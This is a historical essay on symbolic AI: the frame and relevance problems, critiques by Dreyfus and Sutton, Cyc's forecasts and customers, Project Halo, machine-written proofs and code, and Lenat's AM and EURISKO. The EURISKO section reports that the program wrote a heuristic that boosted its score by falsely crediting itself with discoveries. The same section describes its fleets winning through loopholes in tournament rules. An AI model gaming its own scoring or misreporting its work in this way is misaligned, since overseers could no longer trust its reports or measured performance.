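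Researchers therefore developed non-monotonic logics, in which new premises can cancel earlier conclusions. *Current and Future Challenges in Knowledge Representation and Reasoning* (2023) lists several from 1980, including McCarthy's circumscription, which limits reasoning to the cases with as few exceptions as possible, and Raymond Reiter's default logic, which adds rules for what one may reasonably assume.

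These logics had trouble with even small examples. In the Yale shooting problem, which Steve Hanks and McDermott published in 1987, a turkey named Fred is alive and a gun is unloaded. Someone loads the gun, waits and then shoots at Fred. The right conclusion is that Fred dies. But suppose the logic's rule is to select the story with the fewest changes. In one story, the gun stays loaded and the shot kills Fred. In another, the gun unloads itself during the wait and Fred survives. Apart from the loading, each story contains one change, so the rule doesn't favor either.

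Later methods avoid this. Reiter's 1991 method uses one complete statement for each property. In the painting example, an object is blue after an action if and only if the action was painting it blue, or it was already blue and the action was not painting it another colour. The larger example then needs 1,000 long statements instead of 99,500 frame axioms. The method uses ordinary monotonic logic, and *Reasoning about Action* (2011) notes that a number of researchers consider such logic sufficient in many cases. But the programmer has to know every way a colour can change. To allow for the pot of paint, someone must rewrite the statement about colour. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy nonetheless judges the technical frame problem more or less solved.

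Yudkowsky thought that non-monotonic logics were the wrong tool for many cases. In *Artificial Addition* he prefers Judea Pearl's graphical models, which represent causes and effects with probabilities. His example is a burglar alarm that a small earthquake can also set off. Suppose that a burglary happens on one night in 1,000 and an earthquake, independently, on one night in 10,000, and that either one always sets off the alarm and nothing else does. When the alarm rings, the probability of a burglary is 0.001 / 0.0011, or about 91 percent. If the owner then hears that there was an earthquake, the probability falls back to 0.1 percent, because the earthquake fully explains the alarm. A default rule can withdraw the conclusion that there was a burglary, but it doesn't provide these probabilities. People can still write a graphical model by hand, with labelled variables, so this is a criticism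 of logic and not of hand entry or symbols.

Philosophers were more interested in how a system works out what is relevant, which none of these methods explains. Suppose a robot takes a cup from a cupboard. The cup's location has changed and the room temperature has not, but if the cup held a spoon, the spoon has moved too. A robot with millions of stored beliefs can't check them all after each movement. Most symbolic programs update the facts that bear directly on the goal and leave the rest alone, which McDermott called letting sleeping dogs lie. This works if the programmer knows in advance which facts to update.

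The philosopher Jerry Fodor argued that in principle anything could be relevant. Relevance also changes with the task. When the robot is making tea, it matters that it can now fill the cup, but when it is cleaning the cupboard, it matters that the shelf is now bare. A programmer could write rules about what is relevant in each context, but the robot would then have to recognise the context, and Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher and long-standing critic of AI, thought this led to an infinite regress. Minsky (1990) makes a related point in *Logical vs. Analogical or Symbolic vs. Connectionist or Neat vs. Scruffy*. Two armchairs of the same shape are alike for sitting in but quite different for carrying upstairs if one is much heavier, so a system has to classify things by what it can use them for as well as by their features.

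McDermott replied that people also overlook consequences, as beginners at chess do, so a robot only needs to be right often enough. Fodor thought this did not help the designer decide what the robot may safely ignore. White (2008) answers Fodor more directly in *Causality, Modality, and Explanation*, arguing that Fodor's critique rests on assumptions about logical form that not every non-monotonic theory shares, and that it does not apply to a reworked version of one such theory.

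The relevance problem counts against explicit, sentence-like representations whether people or machines wrote them, and some philosophers think neural networks face it too. In practice, language models usually pick out what matters in a question without hand-written rules of relevance. This makes Fodor's general pessimism about computers hard to defend, but it is only weak evidence that explicit rules could do the same.

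### Skill without rules

Dreyfus also thought that much human skill does not consist in following rules. A learner driver may change gear at a speed the instructor names, but an experienced driver just changes gear and often can't say what prompted it. According to Mitchell, expert systems coped badly with new situations because the experts who wrote the rules likewise relied on common sense they were not aware of, so they never put it into the program.

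The experienced driver may not be following a rule, even if an observer could write one that fits the driver's behavior. Harnad, drawing on Wittgenstein, distinguishes following a rule from behaving in accordance with it. A thermostat turns the furnace on below 70 degrees and off above it, but it contains no representation of that rule. The same could be true of drivers.

However, a machine can match a human skill without copying how people do it. The chess program that beat Garry Kasparov, the world champion, in 1997 relied on massive search, and nobody had to extract his intuition to build it. A symbol system could also, in principle, simulate a neural network that had learned to drive. Its explicit rules would then be about multiplying and adding numbers, with no rule about when to change gear, and no team could have chosen the numbers by hand.

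In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, his critique from the 1960s, Dreyfus sorted intelligent activity into four classes. *The 30-Year Cycle In The AI Debate* (2018) reports that he saw a role for AI in the class he called "simple formal". He suggested that pattern recognition and translation might need a different type of computer, but neural networks, a different type of program, now do both on ordinary digital computers.

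His objection is a strong one against hand entry, because people cannot write down rules they don't know. He also meant it as an objection to explicit representation in general, but there his case is weaker. He favoured an account in which past experience shapes the brain's dynamics so that suitable responses come readily, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that he did not explain how such a mind would work out what is relevant in an unfamiliar case.

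### Logics too rich to reason in

The more a formal language can express, the harder it usually is to compute what follows from statements in it. Even in the simplest logic, where statements are true or false and combine through "and", "or" and "not", n basic statements allow 2ⁿ combinations of truth values. For 300 statements this is about 2 × 10⁹⁰, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Good methods avoid checking nearly all of these combinations on typical problems, but on some problems they become hopelessly slow.

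First-order logic adds variables and the words "all" and "some", and common sense needs at least that much. In 1936, Alonzo Church and Alan Turing independently proved that no procedure can decide, for every statement in this logic, whether it follows from given premises. If the statement does follow, a systematic search will eventually find a proof. If it doesn't, the search may run forever without showing that no proof exists. Default assumptions add to the problem. An engine that assumes a colour stayed the same unless something contradicts this has to check that nothing does, and no program can always complete that check.

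Undecidability alone doesn't distinguish symbolic AI from its rivals, because people and neural networks can't settle every question in first-order logic either. A designer can restrict the language so that reasoning always finishes, or accept that the system will miss some conclusions, as Cyc's builders did with their specialised modules.

The practical problem of finding good shortcuts remains for any large body of expressive axioms, including one that a machine wrote. It is worse for a hand-built system if people also have to discover and program each shortcut. A program that learned where to search would reduce the work while still using symbols.

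### The bitter lesson

In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) argues from the history of AI. The chess program that beat Kasparov disappointed most computer chess researchers, who had been trying to use human understanding of the game. The same thing happened in Go about 20 years later, with programs that used search and learned from self-play. In a 1970s speech recognition competition, programs that used knowledge of words, speech sounds and the human vocal tract lost to statistical methods that did much more computation. In computer vision, neural networks replaced methods that searched for edges and other features chosen by people.

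In each case, Sutton sees built-in knowledge help at first and then plateau, until a general method that can use more computation overtakes it. Researchers are drawn to built-in knowledge because computing power changes little during a single project, though it grows enormously over longer periods. If the price of computation halves every two years, the same money buys about 33,000 times as much after thirty years, while people type no faster. Thirty years is the length of the programme that Lenat and Feigenbaum had in mind.

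Sutton also argues that the contents of minds are endlessly complex, so researchers should build in methods of discovery rather than what people have already discovered. The two methods he names that seem to scale without limit are search and learning. Because search has always been central to symbolic AI, his argument counts against entering knowledge by hand but not against using symbols.

Goel, a computer scientist who edited *AI Magazine* until 2021, thinks the successes of neural networks owe more to designed-in knowledge than their supporters admit. For example, engineers structure some image networks to recognise an object wherever it appears in the picture, and the Go program AlphaGo combined its networks with tree search. Sutton also mentions this kind of image network, but regards its built-in assumptions as minimal compared with what earlier researchers put in.

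Lenat could have given a better reply, that he meant hand entry to prepare for learning, not to compete with it. None of Sutton's examples is a project of that kind. But this reply only helps if the learning begins before some other method reaches general intelligence. Sutton's argument forecasts which approach will win, so it would still hold if someone showed that hand entry could have succeeded eventually.

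### Yudkowsky's verdict and Minsky's

In 2008 Yudkowsky wrote that he did not expect GOFAI systems ever to become generally intelligent, even on a computer as big as the moon. He thought logic was good for getting from clear-cut facts to compact general laws and for checking that each step preserves truth, but that this was only a small part of thinking. In his view, the person who typed in that Socrates was human did much of the real cognitive work behind a program about Socrates.

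He warned against reaching this verdict by counting failures. A thousand programs written in Prolog, a logic programming language, had not produced general intelligence, but they had all run on silicon too, and their failure was no reason to abandon silicon. He added that neural networks had also gone 30 years without producing general intelligence. He thought too many people treated logic and neural networks as the only options, and so took every failure of one as support for the other.

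Yudkowsky was right that a failure alone doesn't establish its cause, but he went too far in denying that the failures were even suggestive evidence. If someone predicts that a system will start learning by itself at a certain size, and it reaches that size and doesn't, the prediction loses some credibility whatever the cause. The evidence is weaker when nobody made a prediction that precise, as was the case with most of those programs.

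Minsky also had a low opinion of purely symbolic systems, and of purely connectionist ones (neural networks). He thought that symbolic systems couldn't represent the loose, approximate connections that suggest new ideas, and that networks couldn't reason well. He wanted large systems that hold several kinds of representation at once and switch to another when one fails. For instance, a person who hears "Mary gave Jack the book" might picture the scene, recall how giving usually goes and guess at Mary's motives. Yudkowsky was unimpressed by proposals to combine logic with neural networks, because a compromise between two methods isn't necessarily better than a third method.

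Minsky's account of where hand-written rules fail has held up better than his 1990 claim that neural networks were far weaker than symbolic programs at parsing and at reasoning toward goals. Language models now do both. When he wrote, robots could already assemble complicated machinery in factories, where conditions stay much the same, but they could not help with ordinary housework, where each new situation brought more exceptions to the rules.

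## What Cyc, expert systems and later AI show about the two cases

People have been adding to Cyc since 1984, long enough to check most of what Lenat and his critics predicted. In *Obituary for Cyc*, Liu (2025) reconstructed the project's history from papers, talks, news reports and archived web pages. By Liu's count, Cyc has taken about 2,000 person-years and $200 million and holds about 30 million assertions. That averages 15,000 assertions per person-year, at just under $7 per assertion. Lenat and Feigenbaum had budgeted a tenth of that labour and a quarter of that money for the hand-building stage.

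### Cyc's forecasts

Lenat's target for Cyc rose from one million rules to two million and then four. In Wired's interview *CYC-O*, he explained why: "We drastically underestimated how ambiguous humans are." He thought people would have to add another 20 to 40 million pieces of common knowledge over the next decade. He also expected Cyc to recognize an allusion to Theseus and the Minotaur by 1997.

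Lenat (1995) compared entering knowledge by hand to priming a pump. He said that after enough hand entry, knowledge would start to flow in by itself. Readers can use Liu's essay to compare Lenat's later forecasts with what happened.

| Year | Assertions in Cyc | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1995 | 1 million | Cyc would start learning by reading and by its own discoveries within ten years | It had not done so by 2005 |
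| 2001 | 1.5 million | With help from the public, Cyc would have 100 million assertions by 2007 | It had about 15 million in 2015 |
| 2015 | 15 million | The pump was 95 percent primed | In 2023 staff still checked every new axiom by hand |

The last row matters most for Lenat's case. If 15 million assertions were 95 percent of what Cyc needed, then about 16 million would have been enough, and Cyc now has nearly twice that. This counts against the defense that Cyc is still too small because it never came near 100 million. In 2023 Lenat and Marcus wrote that Cyc still needed better language understanding, which Lenat had originally argued the hand-entered common sense would supply.

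If knowledge makes further learning easier, new entries should also have become cheaper. Liu estimates that an assertion cost about $5 between 1990 and 2010 and about 70 cents after 2015. This gives Lenat some support, but the drop could also reflect a change in the kind of knowledge being added. Many of the later additions were for particular customers, and it is easier to formalise a business rule that someone has already written down than to work out what everyone knows about fruit. If the system had begun to learn by reading text on its own, the cost would probably have fallen by much more than a factor of seven.

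Counting assertions is a crude measure. Lenat estimated that a single rule took about 80 minutes to write, test and correct. For a database about terrorism, lightly trained specialists could enter up to 100 simple facts an hour, such as when a group was founded. At that rate, they could enter more than 130 facts in the time one of Lenat's rules took, but each rule or fact counts as one assertion.

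### What Cyc's customers got

Cycorp stayed in business by selling Cyc's services. Stanford Magazine's *He taught AI the facts of life* names the CIA, Goldman Sachs and the Cleveland Clinic among the organisations that turned to Cyc for help with preventing terrorism, detecting insider trading and streamlining databases. According to MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 years worth of knowledge finally goes to work* (2016), doctors at the Cleveland Clinic were meant to type requests such as "Find patients with bacteria after a pericardial window" (a surgical opening to drain fluid from around the heart). The system was supposed to find the patients and explain why it chose each one.

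Liu describes an earlier version at the clinic that needed the user's help to understand such requests. Cyc suggested possible readings of each phrase, and the user clicked on the right ones to build the query. Still, the clinic provides the best published evidence for the Breadth Hypothesis, Lenat and Feigenbaum's claim that specialised problems draw on general knowledge. Lenat said that the work there needed about 120,000 new assertions, or 0.5 percent of the knowledge base, and that 95 percent of the assertions Cyc used in its answers were already in the knowledge base before that work.

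This evidence would be more convincing if someone had compared Cyc with an ordinary medical database containing the same 120,000 additions. Without that comparison, we can't tell how many of the older assertions were needed. Liu quotes former employees who suspected that some customers would have done nearly as well with simpler software. They also wrote that many of Cyc's results came from algorithms that programmers had written for a particular project, sometimes the night before a demonstration. These comments were posted anonymously on an online forum, so they deserve limited weight.

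The evidence from Cyc's intelligence work is mostly anecdotal. Cyc reportedly suggested that terrorists might send anthrax through the post six months before it happened. It also generated a scenario in which a thousand trained dolphins carrying explosives attacked the Hoover Dam. A program that generates many scenarios will sometimes be right, and neither account includes the number of other suggestions.

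Ramanathan Guha, who worked on Cyc in its early years, told Stanford Magazine that techniques rooted in Cyc have affected most people's lives, including ways of reasoning at scale and of representing context. That would make Cyc a worthwhile research project, but it has little bearing on whether the knowledge base was on its way to general intelligence. At a 2018 meeting of expert-system pioneers, a speaker from Cycorp described the firm as the last surviving large expert-system company.

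Outsiders know little about what Cyc can do, because Cycorp published few results and took most of its public documentation offline between 2014 and 2016. Ernest Davis and Gary Marcus, both sympathetic to symbolic AI, complained in 2015 that nobody had published a systematic evaluation. Cyc may therefore be better at some kinds of reasoning than outsiders can show. Cycorp is much less likely to have hidden an ability to read, since it had a strong commercial reason to demonstrate one, and Lenat was still describing hand-checked entries in the year he died.

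### A chemistry exam for three knowledge bases

Project Halo is the closest thing to a public test of Cyc. Paul Allen's company, Vulcan Inc., wanted a program that could answer new questions about science. In 2002 it hired teams from Cycorp, SRI International and the German company Ontoprise. Each team had four months to encode 70 pages of the syllabus for Advanced Placement (AP) chemistry, a first-year college course that American students can take in high school.

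Vulcan then locked the three systems on its own servers and released 100 new questions. Half were multiple choice, and the rest had several parts or asked for a short explanation. The teams had two weeks to translate the questions into their formal languages, and a committee checked that no translation added or omitted anything important. Three chemistry professors graded the answers and, separately, the explanations.

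*Project Halo Update* (Gunning, Chaudhri and colleagues, 2010) reports that the systems answered between 30 and 50 percent of the questions correctly. The organisers compared this to a 3 on the exam's five-point scale, close to the human candidates' average of 2.82. They had privately set the bar high, hoping to expose the technology's weaknesses, and were surprised at how well it did.

Cycorp scored slightly below both SRI and Ontoprise, even though its knowledge base was about a hundred times as large as either of theirs and Ontoprise had started from nothing. Cycorp lost some marks because of how Cyc handled multiple-choice questions. When Cyc couldn't prove any of the options, it tried to rule out the wrong ones, and if two were left it gave both and scored nothing. That doesn't explain the whole gap, because SRI also did clearly better than Cycorp on the free-form questions, where a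 little common sense was supposed to be useful.

Cyc explained every answer it got right, and the graders rarely found a mistake in its reasoning. But they found the explanations hard to follow. Some ran to more than 16 pages and buried the important chemistry under trivial steps.

All three systems failed when asked how the 3 in HNO₃ differs from a 3 written in front of HNO₃. The first is the number of oxygen atoms in one molecule, and the second is the number of molecules. The organisers concluded that the systems had the relevant knowledge but no method for working out how two things differ. This is a problem for Lenat and Feigenbaum's view that intelligence needs a great deal of knowledge but no sophisticated new control structure.

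The exam was only a limited test of the Breadth Hypothesis. Cycorp used a cut-down Cyc with 6,000 concepts from its free version, 8,000 selected from the full knowledge base and 1,000 new ones. The organisers had also chosen chemistry partly because the material was self-contained. If general knowledge helps mainly in unexpected situations, a chemistry exam is unlikely to show much of the benefit.

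Each team spent about $10,000 per page, so a 1,000-page textbook would cost $10 million. Gunning and colleagues considered it impractical to use specialists in knowledge representation on a large scale, so the next phase tried to do without them. Its system, AURA, let physicists, chemists and biologists enter knowledge themselves after about 20 hours of training, mostly by drawing diagrams of concepts and the relations between them. Other people could then ask questions in simplified English after four hours of training.

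AURA's designers covered about 60 pages in each subject and aimed at the kinds of knowledge needed to answer roughly half of the AP questions. They left out automatic reading of the textbook because they did not expect any such method to come close to the precision they needed.

### Keeping rules up to date

Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC), a computer manufacturer, used an expert system called XCON to work out which components a customer's order required and how they fitted together. XCON was one of the great commercial successes of hand-written rules and reportedly saved $40 million a year. *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* (Soloway and colleagues, 1987) reports that after seven years the system had 6,200 rules, and that about half of them changed every year, which is roughly a dozen every working day.

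XCON still performed satisfactorily, but it was getting harder to change. DEC responded by designing a new rule language, RIME, and rewriting the system in it. As a set of rules grows, a new rule may interact with thousands of others, so the person adding it has to know more about the existing ones.

Cyc may need less revision than XCON did. XCON's rules described a product range that DEC kept adding to, while common-sense facts, such as that animals have heads, rarely change. Cyc also has microtheories to keep conflicting assumptions apart, which XCON lacked. XCON is stronger evidence about the specialised knowledge that Lenat's programme would have had to add later, in fields such as medicine, law and engineering, where the facts change so often that maintaining them by hand would never end.

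### What learned systems did without hand entry

Paul Allen later founded the Allen Institute for AI, which returned to science exams with a system called Aristo. In 2019 Aristo scored over 90 percent on the multiple-choice questions without diagrams in New York's science exam for 13- and 14-year-olds. Most of the recent improvement came from neural language models trained on large amounts of text. Four years later, OpenAI reported a score of 4 out of 5 on AP chemistry for its language model GPT-4, which took the exam without anyone encoding the syllabus for it or translating the questions into logic.

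The comparison with Halo is imperfect because GPT-4 had probably read many chemistry textbooks and old exam papers, while Halo's teams worked from 70 pages. But learning from textbooks is what AURA's designers thought no automatic method could yet do well enough.

Lenat thought word statistics could not resolve pronouns, so pronouns test his argument more directly. The Winograd schema challenge uses sentences with an ambiguous pronoun, in which changing one word changes what the pronoun refers to. By 2019 a neural network was getting about 90 percent of the original set right. Cycorp never published a score for Cyc. The network had first learned from ordinary text and then practised on some 40,000 similar puzzles that people were paid to write. Writing them took human labour, but the writers did not have to state the common sense behind any answer.

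By late 2026 language models could hold long conversations, write working software and prove new theorems. They still make mistakes that a person would not, and how well they understand what they read is debatable. But Lenat was wrong that a program could not get started on reading without a large base of hand-entered common sense. Writers do leave out what everyone knows, as he said, but language models can recover enough of it from how people write about everything else.

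In his 2008 debate with Yudkowsky, Hanson was wrong to assume that AI systems would be able to use Cyc well before they could use ordinary human writing. His expectation that serious AI projects would want Cyc's content has also fared badly. No leading language model is known to depend on it, although Cycorp's secrecy may partly explain this. Hanson was right that Cyc gave little reason to expect human-level AI soon. His broader point that content matters a great deal looks stronger than his example, since language models owe much of their ability to the enormous body of human knowledge they learned from text.

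Yudkowsky was right about Cyc, but he deserves only modest credit, because by 2008 most AI researchers would have said the same. His scepticism about neural networks would have steered a researcher away from the method that succeeded.

### A theorem from draft to proof

Learned systems now produce formal symbols in large quantities, and in mathematics a symbolic program often checks the result, so symbols are not obsolete. An example from January 2026 is small enough to follow in full, though AI systems have since proved much harder theorems.

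The problem is number 728 in an online collection of questions by the mathematician Paul Erdős. It concerns whole numbers a, b and n for which a! × b! divides n! × (a + b − n)! exactly, where n! is the product of all the whole numbers from 1 to n. For example, if a = 5, b = 6 and n = 10, then 5! × 6! is 86,400 and 10! × 1! is 3,628,800, which is 42 times as large. Here a + b is only 1 more than n. Erdős asked whether the excess can be at least some fixed multiple of the logarithm of n, for infinitely many n, when a and b are both a sizeable fraction of n.

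1. Kevin Barreto gave the problem to GPT-5.2 Pro, a language model from OpenAI. It produced an argument, which it strengthened after people commented on a first attempt.
2. The argument chooses a = m, b = m + k and n = 2m, so that the excess is k. The question then becomes whether one binomial coefficient, "m + k choose k", divides another, "2m choose m".
3. This can be checked one prime at a time. By a theorem of Ernst Kummer's from the 19th century, the number of times a prime p divides "2m choose m" is the number of carries when one adds m to itself in base p. A counting argument shows that some values of m produce enough carries for all the relevant primes at once.
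4. Aristotle, an AI system from the company Harmonic, wrote the proof in Lean, a formal language for mathematics.
5. Lean's checker went through the proof and confirmed that every step followed from the rules of its logic.
6. Mathematicians considered whether the formal statement was the one Erdős had in mind, since his wording was ambiguous, and translated the proof back into ordinary mathematics.

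The learned systems supplied all the ideas and wrote the symbols. The proof checker made it unnecessary to trust those systems, but it could not help with the last step because it had no access to what Erdős meant.

Lean proofs usually rely on Mathlib, a hand-built library of more than 200,000 theorems that volunteers have formalised over several years. It may have done more for AI than any other large collection of hand-entered formal knowledge. It has two advantages over Cyc. Mathematicians agree on what its terms mean, and the checker rejects any theorem whose proof doesn't work, whereas no program can check a commonsense claim such as "happy people smile" in this way.

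### Programs that models write

Machines now also write computer code, which is another kind of explicit symbol. In FunSearch, which Google DeepMind announced in 2023, a language model writes many short programs, an ordinary program runs and scores them, and the language model then builds on the best ones. One task was to choose as many points as possible from an eight-dimensional grid, with three positions along each dimension, so that no three points lie on a line. The best previous answer had 496 points, and FunSearch found one with 512. The successful program is short enough for a mathematician to read, unlike the network that wrote it.

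A program can also describe how a small world works. WorldCoder, a system that Hao Tang, Darren Key and Kevin Ellis built in 2024, explores simple games such as Sokoban, in which the player pushes boxes around a warehouse. A language model writes a Python program that predicts the result of each move. When a prediction is wrong, the model revises the program. The system uses the current version to plan its moves.

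Code of this kind avoids the simplest version of the frame problem. A program for moving an object might look like this:

```
def move(thing, place):
    thing.position = place
```

Nothing in the program changes the object's colour, so nobody needs to write a frame axiom for it. The harder problem of relevance remains. If a cup has a spoon in it, the program is wrong until someone or something accounts for the spoon. In WorldCoder, the language model has to do this. So far this has worked in small, tidy worlds, which are far simpler than a kitchen.

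### Whether machine-written symbols vindicate anyone

Marcus thinks later AI systems vindicate the symbolic tradition. He had argued for years that neural networks would need symbolic tools, and in 2025 he pointed out that leading models did better on hard tests when they could write and run code. One example is the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one at a time, without ever putting a larger disc on a smaller one. With ten discs it takes at least 1,023 moves. A network that writes out every move is likely to make a mistake, whereas a program of a few lines gets them all right. Researchers at Apple found in 2025 that the best models of the time failed on the larger versions when they had to list the moves themselves.

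One reply is that the tools may be convenient rather than necessary. In July 2025, experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the best school-age mathematicians. They wrote their proofs in ordinary language, without a proof checker. Marcus could say that written reasoning is also a string of symbols, which is true. But if that counts, almost every language model is neurosymbolic, and the claim that networks need symbols no longer predicts anything. His argument is stronger when it is about reliability, since people use calculators for long sums and there is no reason to expect a neural network to be better off without one.

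Lenat was right that explicit symbols are valuable for long chains of exact reasoning. His last paper suggested that a symbolic system could check a language model's output, which resembles what Lean now does for proofs. But he expected that people would have to write the symbols before learning could begin. Instead, learning came first, and the resulting systems can write symbols faster than any team of ontologists. Python interpreters and proof checkers also contain none of the common sense that took up most of Cyc's budget.

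The evidence supports some of his critics' claims better than others. Sutton objected to building in human knowledge by hand, and the evidence fits that objection well, with Mathlib as a partial exception. The broader claim that intelligence can't consist of manipulating symbols has less support. Nobody has built a generally capable system from symbols alone, or shown that doing so is impossible. A machine that wrote and revised its own rules would avoid many of the objections to Cyc, though in all the impressive cases so far, a neural network writes the rules.

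Many AI researchers still expected symbols to play a large part when the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) surveyed them for a report it published in March 2025. The survey had 475 participants, and 76 percent of those who answered the question thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. About six in ten estimated that symbolic techniques would have to make up at least half of what human-level reasoning requires. These were opinions, mostly from academics, and they predate the mathematical results of 2026. The survey also didn't distinguish people who wanted more hand-written rules from people who would be satisfied with a neural network that writes and runs its own programs.

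## EURISKO, a symbolic program that rewrote its own rules

Lenat worked on EURISKO for several years before he started Cyc. EURISKO was a symbolic program that could write and revise its own heuristics. It designed the winning fleets in two national war-game tournaments. It also produced a heuristic that raised its own score by recording itself as the source of discoveries it had not made.

### AM, the Automated Mathematician

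EURISKO grew out of AM, the program Lenat wrote for his 1976 doctorate. AM started from concepts in set theory, such as equality and union, and modified and combined them in search of new ones, with no particular problem to solve. *What makes a theorem interesting?*, a 2026 paper on automated discovery, describes how AM's heuristics scored every concept. A concept could score well by having many examples, for instance, or by being connected to other high-scoring concepts, and AM used the scores to choose what to explore next.

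Haase, who had partly reimplemented both of Lenat's programs, explains in *Discovery Systems* (1987) how AM got from sets to numbers. AM could already test whether two lists were identical, and it loosened that test into one for whether they were the same length. A heuristic then looked for a standard form that would make any two lists of the same length identical. It replaced every element with the symbol T, so that (A B C) and (X Y Z) both became (T T T). Lenat named these lists of Ts "Numbers".

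AM went on to define addition, multiplication and divisors. One of its heuristics was to define a new concept whenever some but not all examples of one concept also belonged to another. Some numbers have exactly two divisors, so AM used this heuristic to define the primes. Another heuristic restricted addition to primes. The sums seemed to include all the even numbers, which led AM to a version of Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number greater than two is the sum of two primes.

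*Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own* (Johnson, 1984), a magazine-style profile based on interviews with Lenat, reports that AM's share of good concepts then fell from 62.5 percent to less than 10 percent. After about 200 discoveries, it was defining things like numbers that are both odd and even. Lenat suspected that heuristics written for sets were a poor guide to arithmetic. The share rose slightly when he added some new heuristics by hand, so he set out to build a program that would find new ones for itself.

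### How EURISKO changed a heuristic

EURISKO stored each concept as a frame, which Lenat called a unit. This is part of the unit for a weapon in a war game, from Lenat, in *A Program That Learns New Heuristics and Domain Concepts* (1983):

```
Name:       EnergyGun
IsA:        (DefensiveWeaponType OffensiveWeaponType PhysGameObj)
Worth:      100
MyWorth:    400
MyCreator:  DLenat
```

Scores ran from 0 to 1,000. `Worth` was the value of energy guns to a fleet. It started at 500 and fell as simulated battles showed that ships could carry enough armour to be immune to the guns. `MyWorth` was the unit's value to EURISKO's own research. It dropped from 500 to 400 after the program spent time comparing energy guns with other weapons and learned little. `MyCreator` named the person or heuristic that made the unit.

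Heuristics were units too. They had scores and creators, and their conditions and actions sat in separate slots. For example, one slot held a quick test of whether the heuristic might be relevant, and another held a slower test of whether it really was. One heuristic could therefore examine, copy or alter another just as it would alter a concept in mathematics.

EURISKO kept an agenda for each broad topic, such as games or number theory, that listed tasks in order of priority with reasons for doing each one. It picked a topic, rechecked the reasons for the top task, and moved the task down if those reasons were no longer valid. It then ran the heuristics relevant to the chosen task and recorded how well they worked. Lenat describes what happened when this process reached a heuristic called H12.

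1. H12 had a long record of success. Another heuristic advised generalising any operation with such a record, so it put the task of generalising H12 on an agenda.
2. When EURISKO got to that task, one heuristic found that H12's quick test joined its conditions with "and". It changed "and" to "or" and saved the result as a new heuristic, H12′.
3. EURISKO tried H12′ out. The looser test passed much more often, but H12′ was never truly relevant in any more cases than H12, and the new test was no faster.
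4. EURISKO deleted H12′ and wrote several heuristics that would each have prevented the mistake. One of them said never to replace "and" with "or" in a heuristic's conditions. Another said never to generalise a quick test at all.
5. Most of these were likely to be too sweeping, so EURISKO followed each of them only some of the time and kept records of the results. It eventually kept the first permanently, along with a variant of the second.

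EURISKO had therefore changed a rule, found that the change was bad, and written a new rule about how to change rules.

EURISKO could also edit some of its own code. In Lisp, EQUAL tests whether two structures have the same contents, and the faster EQ tests whether they are the same object. EURISKO found that EQ was a special case of EQUAL and swapped one for the other in parts of its code. This occasionally improved the program, but most of the swaps from EQUAL to EQ introduced bugs. Lenat had hoped that EURISKO would also rewrite the loops that chose its topics and tasks, but its attempts always caused bugs.

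### The Traveller tournaments

In the Trillion Credit Squadron tournament, based on the science-fiction game Traveller, each player had a trillion credits to spend on a fleet of up to 100 ships. The battles needed little skill, so the design of the fleets usually decided the winner. Each ship had about 50 features with around ten options each, which allows roughly 10⁵⁰ designs for a single ship.

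Lenat entered 146 concepts by hand to describe the game. He also supplied a starting fleet of 20 large, fairly fast ships, each with one huge gun, which was close to what most human players brought. EURISKO changed this fleet, simulated battles between the old and new versions, and looked for rules to explain why one beat the other. The changes were random at first. EURISKO then found patterns, such as the advantage of more ships, smaller ships and heavier armour, and used them to guide further changes. According to Johnson, it simulated about 10,000 battles.

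The fleet Lenat took to the 1981 tournament had 96 ships, most of them slow, heavily armoured and equipped with many small weapons. In a typical battle, the first exchange of fire left EURISKO with 81 ships and its opponent with 15 of its 20. Three exchanges later, EURISKO had 46 ships and its opponent had 1. EURISKO won the tournament, and several opponents resigned early, one without firing a shot.

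The fleet also had a tiny, unarmed ship that normal enemy ships could not hit. EURISKO had found this design by accident, when a lifeboat survived round after round of a simulated battle in which the rest of its fleet had sunk. In the final, Lenat pointed out to his opponent that if EURISKO were losing, it could leave this ship in front, withdraw the others for repairs and start the battle again. The opponent did some calculations and surrendered.

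The organisers changed the rules for 1982 and banned repairs during battle. Lenat told Johnson that they announced the final rules only about a week before the tournament. Some of what EURISKO had learned still applied, including a heuristic that the best design is usually nearly, but not quite, extreme. It produced a fleet of mostly very fast ships with no armour, and won again. According to Lenat, the organisers then said they would end the tournaments if he entered and won a third time, so he stopped.

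Lenat gave himself 60% of the credit for the first win and EURISKO 40%. EURISKO ran overnight, and each morning he reviewed its results, removing heuristics he thought were wrong and rewarding those he understood and liked. He thought neither he nor the program could have won alone. He credited EURISKO with all the innovative designs, and nobody connected with the program had played the game before, but his daily choices were part of the learning process. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, a 2026 survey, cites a 1987 argument by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber that EURISKO's practical success depended heavily on a user who judged its output and pruned its bad heuristics.

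The wins are also weak evidence about naval strategy because, as Lenat openly acknowledged, EURISKO had mostly found loopholes in the game's rules. Under one rule, a hit on a ship's crew cut its size to the next lower power of ten, so 370 people became 100 and 82 became 10. EURISKO designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101, so the first hit left 100, which was still enough.

### Why progress stalled

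AM defined its concepts as short Lisp programs. For example, a couple of lines tested whether something was a set of sets by checking that it was a set and that each of its members was one too. If AM replaced "set" with "list" in this code, it got the definition of a list of lists, which is also a sensible concept. Lisp is so close to mathematics that small changes to a short program often produced something meaningful. But as AM built on its discoveries, the definitions grew to half a page, and the same kinds of change rarely produced anything meaningful. Lenat wrote that this made AM's success seem much more like a fluke.

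Heuristics had no such natural fit with Lisp. In *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work* (1984), Lenat and Brown acknowledge that getting a program to discover new heuristics was much harder than Lenat had expected, and they conclude that the choice of representation is crucial. In Lenat's early attempts, a heuristic's condition or action could run to more than a page of code, and changing it nearly always made it useless. The success rate recovered only after he divided heuristics among dozens of specialised slots, which cut the average piece of code from 60 lines to 3. EURISKO later proposed some new kinds of slot, but people did much of the work of finding a representation in which small changes would be useful.

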